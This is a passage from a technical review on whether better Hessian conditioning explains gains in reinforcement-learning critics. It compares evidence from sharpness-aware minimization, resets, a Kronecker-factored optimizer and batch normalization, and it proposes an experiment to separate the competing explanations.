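Rescaling a critic's weights can change the condition number κ of its Hessian without changing what the critic can represent, as in the earlier example where κ fell from 100 to 1. More generally, if θ = Tφ for an invertible matrix T, the Hessian with respect to φ is TᵀHT, and a gradient step in φ moves θ by −ηTTᵀ∇L. Changing coordinates therefore has the same effect as multiplying the gradient by the preconditioner TTᵀ, so a different optimizer can improve the conditioning of the same network on the same loss.

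A convincing test would meet five conditions:

- All critics have the same architecture and the same loss, including its scale.
- The intervention improves the spectrum that the optimizer faces, which for Adam is that of the preconditioned Hessian, and measurements during training confirm this.
- The effective learning rate follows the same course in every critic.
- Exploration is the same, for example because all critics learn from one shared replay buffer.
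- The researchers measure the return as well as the spectrum, with enough seeds to detect a realistic difference.

Exploration can affect both the Hessian spectrum and the return. A less random policy finds different rewards, and *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* reports that its objective is also sharper. Two agents that explore differently can therefore differ in both sharpness and return, even if sharpness and return don't affect each other.

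No published experiment on critics seems to meet all five conditions, but several meet some of them.

### Sharpness-aware minimization and resets

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) steers training towards flat regions of the loss. At each update it moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ρ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖).

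In *PLASTIC*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2023) tested SAM on Atari-100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows only 100,000 agent steps per game. Their base agent was Rainbow trained on randomly shifted images. They compared SAM with layer normalization (LN) and with resets, which re-randomized the last layers' weights every 40,000 updates but kept the image encoder and replay buffer. They also tested a SAC-based agent on 11 DeepMind Control Suite tasks with camera images. The table gives interquartile means over ten seeds.

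| Method | Sharpness on Atari | Atari score (human = 1) | Control return (maximum 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | reference | 0.258 | 213 |
| LN | lower | 0.259 | 412 |
| SAM | lower | 0.325 | 278 |
| Resets | much higher than with SAM | 0.343 | 514 |
| All of these, plus a different activation function | low | 0.421 | 565 |

Klein and colleagues conclude from the Atari results that sharpness cannot be the only cause of plasticity loss, because resets outperformed SAM despite much higher sharpness. But the confidence intervals for the two scores overlap (0.314 to 0.373 for resets, 0.296 to 0.354 for SAM), so it is safer to say that the two methods did about equally well at very different levels of sharpness. LN lowered the sharpness without improving the Atari score. Resets were clearly better than SAM on the control tasks, but Lee and colleagues report sharpness only for Atari.

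SAM raised the Atari score by 0.067 on its own and by 0.068 when added to resets, so SAM and resets probably help in different ways. LN didn't raise the score on its own, but raised it by 0.053 when added to resets.

SAM may have helped for some reason other than lower sharpness, since it also changed how many units were active. When Lee and colleagues applied the uphill move only to the image encoder, more units became active in the later layers and the score improved. When they applied it only to the later layers, fewer encoder units were active and the agent did worse than without SAM. They suspect that smoothness and the number of active units "might only scratch the surface" of what determines plasticity.

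SAM is also a poor test of conditioning in the sense of κ. On a quadratic, the curvature is the same everywhere, so SAM cannot find a flatter region, and it enlarges the steep component of each step more than the flat one. For example, at a point in the valley ½(100x² + y²) where the gradient has length 10, SAM with ρ = 0.1, the value in the Atari experiments, doubles the gradient's steep component but increases the flat one by only 1%. Gradient descent would take the same step in a valley with a κ of about 198 instead of 100. Any benefit must come from reaching a different part of the loss surface, where κ could be higher or lower.

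Koster and Kukla (2024), in *Neural Network Plasticity and Loss Sharpness*, tried SAM on sequences of supervised tasks built from handwritten digits. One sequence had 100 tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. At a learning rate of 0.01, accuracy fell about 13 times faster from task to task with SAM than with plain stochastic gradient descent. A penalty on the size of the gradient, which also favours flat regions, made little difference. They suggest that the link between sharpness and plasticity may not be causal. But plain gradient descent lost hardly any plasticity on these tasks, so neither method had much to improve. They also did not check whether the sharpness had fallen.

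### A Kronecker-factored optimizer

Replacing the optimizer is closer to the ideal test than SAM is, since it can change the preconditioned spectrum directly. Adam leaves room for improvement when the valley runs diagonally. The Hessian

[ 50.5 , 49.5 ; 49.5 , 50.5 ]

has eigenvalues 100 and 1. Both parameters have gradients of the same typical size, so Adam divides both steps by the same number and κ stays at 100. A preconditioner that also accounts for the interaction between the two parameters could bring κ down to 1.

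For a layer with 512 × 512 weights, a full preconditioner would have about 69 billion entries. A Kronecker-factored optimizer approximates it with two 512 × 512 matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs, which together have about 524,000 entries. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used one such optimizer, Kron, in PQN agents on ten Atari games. With PQN's usual optimizer, a variant of Adam called RAdam, returns collapsed as the networks became deeper. With Kron and the same networks, agents learned at every depth and width tested, and even those with shallow networks improved.

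The second intervention added skip connections that carried the image encoder's output directly to every later layer. With RAdam, these connections also prevented the collapse and improved the shallow agents. In a large network, the average score rose from 0.25 with one connection to 0.58 with five. The ten game scores for the five-connection network are the same as those the paper gives elsewhere for the combined method, so this comparison probably used Kron throughout.

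The main result comes from using Kron and skip connections together. On 57 Atari games, the combination beat standard PQN in 90% of games, with a median gain of 83%. It also improved PPO in 84% of games, with a median gain of 31%. These figures don't separate Kron's contribution from that of the skip connections, which change the network itself. Only the results for Kron alone bear directly on whether better optimization raises returns.

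The cleanest of these tests uses Simba, an actor-critic design that already has layer normalization and its own skip connections. Creus Castanyer and colleagues replaced its AdamW optimizer with Kron on two humanoid and two dog tasks, including dog-trot, with five seeds each. As the networks grew, returns fell with AdamW but held steady or improved with Kron. This is good evidence that optimization limits the returns of large agents. It is weaker evidence about critics in particular, because the actor's optimizer changed too.

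It is less clear whether better conditioning caused the better returns. The study reports the Hessian trace only for the standard networks, so it does not show that Kron improved the spectrum. It also did not hold the effective learning rate fixed. In Simba, Kron's learning rate was half that of AdamW, and even the same nominal rate can produce steps of different lengths in the two optimizers.

Step size alone had a large effect in PQN. One of the alternatives the paper tests is a learning rate of 0.003 instead of the usual 0.00025. Its scores average 0.16 over the ten games, compared with 0.58 for Kron with skip connections and between −0.27 and −0.22 for the other eight alternatives, which included weight decay and a lower learning rate. So raising the learning rate twelvefold achieved about half of the improvement without better preconditioning.

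Two other optimizers that use curvature, Shampoo and Apollo, performed poorly despite extensive tuning. Shampoo also preconditions each layer with matrices, while Apollo estimates curvature separately for each parameter. If better preconditioning were enough, Shampoo should have worked. It may not have improved the conditioning in practice, but only measurements of the preconditioned spectrum could show this.

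Kron improves sample efficiency but not computing time. Training the largest PQN network took 7 hours 42 minutes with Kron and 1 hour 27 minutes with RAdam.

### Effective learning rate and bounded gradients

The effective learning rate is the main alternative explanation for XQC's performance. Removing or replacing any of XQC's three components raises κ and lowers returns, but it also changes the effective learning rate, which falls towards zero without weight normalization (WN) and is higher with squared error or LN. Only the full XQC critic has both the best conditioning and a nearly constant effective learning rate, so these ablations can't show whether conditioning or the learning rate explains its higher returns.

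The effective learning rate can plausibly explain the benefit of WN without κ, because a critic whose rate keeps falling may adapt too slowly to new targets late in training. Lyle and colleagues also showed in experiments with Rainbow that changing the learning-rate schedule can raise returns with the same network and loss.

The effective learning rate is a worse explanation for BN's advantage over LN, since XQC with LN did even worse at half the learning rate. But Palenicek and colleagues did not match the two critics' effective learning rates throughout training, so this result rules out only the simplest version of the explanation.

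The same problem affects a result on Atari. In *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues increased the number of updates per step from 0.25 to 12. Plain C51 and C51 with LN improved up to 2 updates per step, then declined. C51 with BN and WN kept improving up to 8, where the area under its learning curve was 11.5 times that of plain C51 at 0.25. But the versions with WN used a decaying learning rate and the others a constant one, so the gain could come from the schedule, WN or both.

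Cross-entropy may also succeed because it bounds gradients. This should matter less in PQN, which already rescales any gradient with a norm above 10, but in the earlier Atari comparison PQN with LN clearly improved with cross-entropy, while PQN with BN hardly changed. The benefit for LN may therefore come from something other than a cap on the gradient's norm. However, cross-entropy limits each example's error separately, whereas rescaling shortens the whole batch's gradient without changing each example's share of it, so one large error can still dominate an update.

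### Batch normalization and the quality of the targets

BN can also change returns through the targets, depending on whether it uses statistics from the current batch or stored averages. Stored averages work well in supervised learning, where the data stay the same. In reinforcement learning, both the network and the states change, so the averages can be out of date.

In the C51 experiment on Atari described earlier, Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues changed only the statistics that the target network used to compute the bootstrapped targets. They trained each version for 5 million frames, with three seeds per game.

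| C51 version | Area under the learning curve | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| No normalization | 100% | 100% |
| BN, stored averages in the target network | 48% | 72% |
| BN, current batch in the target network | 154% | 147% |

They also tested intermediate versions, which updated the stored averages with the current batch of next states just before computing each target. They gave the new batch a weight of 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Performance rose steadily with this weight, which supports the explanation that outdated averages were the problem.

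This weakens the inference that BN succeeds by improving conditioning. Both BN versions had the same architecture, loss and optimizer, yet the area under the curve differed by a factor of 3.2. For a given set of weights and a given batch, changing the targets changes only the residual term of the Hessian. The Gauss-Newton term stays the same because it depends on the critic's predictions and not on the targets. BN can therefore help or hurt a great deal depending on how accurate the targets are, since a well-conditioned critic that quickly fits bad targets still estimates values poorly.

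The study does not refute the conditioning explanation, because it measured no Hessians. Bad targets could have led the critic to weights with a much worse κ, which could have slowed learning further. BN may also need both good conditioning and good targets to work. If the two versions had similar spectra throughout training, we could conclude that conditioning did not cause the difference between them, but we would still not know why BN with batch statistics did better than LN. The researchers measured inactive units and feature rank, which were generally better with BN than with LN, but they call this pattern "a descriptive regularity rather than a mechanism" for the returns.

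### From critic loss to return

Even if better conditioning always led to a lower critic loss, returns might not improve. Suppose two actions have true values of 1 and 0.9. A critic that estimates them at 0.94 and 0.95 has a mean squared error of only 0.003 but rates the worse action higher. Estimates of 5 and 3 would put the actions in the right order, despite an error more than 3,000 times larger. In practice, Wang and Ueda's residual-gradient agents reached a much lower loss than DQN on two Atari games but learned almost nothing.

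Faster fitting can do harm when the targets are too high. Suppose all ten actions in the next state are worth 0, and the critic estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. An algorithm such as DQN uses the highest estimate, which averages 1.54, so at γ = 0.99 the target is too high by about 1.52 on average. A critic that fits its targets fully before the next refresh takes on all of that error, while one that moves only a tenth of the way takes on about 0.15. But the slower critic also learns about real rewards more slowly, so whether faster fitting helps depends on how much of each target is signal and how much is error.

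Klein and colleagues describe a feedback loop of overestimation in off-policy agents. The agent bootstraps from actions that are rare in its data and that the critic overrates. The resulting targets produce large errors and gradients, which enlarge the weights and increase the overestimation. With squared error, the residual term of the Hessian grows in proportion to these errors, so a bad spectrum can be a result of overestimation rather than its cause.

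Normalization can weaken this loop without making the loss easier to minimize. Klein and colleagues report that LN reduces overestimation, which might explain LN's large gain on the control tasks in the experiments with SAM. They also describe a method that scales the critic's features to a fixed length. Agents that used it after training heavily on a few early samples could match agents that had not trained this way. But fixing the length also changes the curvature of the output layer, so conditioning may still have contributed.

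Resets may raise returns by making the agent explore, since a freshly reset critic overrates different actions and the agent then tries them. This is another reason the comparison between resets and SAM does not isolate the effect of curvature. But exploration cannot explain every gain. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also applied Kron and skip connections together to several offline algorithms, which learn from fixed datasets and so cannot explore, and performance generally improved. The improvement was largest in a maze task with very sparse rewards.

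Returns also depend on how the agent uses its critic to choose actions. Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues trained PQN with BN on Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. When the agent used stored averages both to choose actions and to compute targets, it finished at −2.77. When it used batch statistics to choose actions but still used stored averages to compute targets, it finished at 20.17. The formulas for the loss and the targets were the same. Better actions also gave the critic different data to learn from, so the higher return may have changed the critic's spectrum.

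### An experiment to separate the explanations

XQC with LN in place of BN would be a good starting point, because the high κ of the LN critics on dog-trot leaves room to improve conditioning. Every arm would have the same architecture, cross-entropy loss, weight normalization and initial weights, and would train its actor with Adam. The arms would take turns collecting episodes for one shared replay buffer, so they all learn from the same data.

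The control arm would train its critic with Adam. The other arms would each change one thing:

- **Better directions.** Kron chooses the direction of each critic update, but the researchers rescale the step in every layer to the length that Adam's step would have had.
- **Different step lengths.** Adam chooses the direction, and each step has the length that Kron would have used at its own tuned learning rate.
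- **Better targets.** The critic trains with Adam, but its targets come from a full XQC agent with BN that learns from the same buffer.

The researchers would also repeat the control and better-directions arms with separate buffers, so that each agent learns only from its own data. The table shows how the return should change relative to the matching control if each explanation alone were true.

| Arm | Conditioning | Effective learning rate | Target quality | Exploration |
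|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better directions, shared buffer | rises | no change | no change | no change |
| Different step lengths | no change | changes | no change | no change |
| Better targets | little change, as the critic still fits slowly | no change | rises | no change |
| Better directions, separate buffers | rises | no change | no change | rises |

At each checkpoint, the researchers would estimate the preconditioned spectrum of every critic on the same batches and with the same fixed targets, and measure conditioning by the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the thousandth largest instead of κ. They would also record the critic loss and compare the predicted values with the returns the policies achieve. If Kron's directions did not improve the spectrum, the experiment could not test the conditioning explanation, regardless of the returns.

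If the spectrum improved and the critic loss fell faster but the return did not rise, slow minimization was not limiting the agent. A growing gap between predicted and actual returns would then suggest that the critic was fitting wrong targets faster. If the return did rise, and better conditioning was the cause, a further arm with a weaker version of Kron's preconditioner should improve both the spectrum and the return by less. That result would help rule out other explanations for Kron's benefit, such as updates that generalize better between states.

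The experiment would need more seeds than the original dog-trot comparison, which used five per design. If returns have a standard deviation of 100 across seeds, 30 seeds per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 72 points. With five seeds per arm, the difference would have to be about 180 points or more for the same chance of detection.
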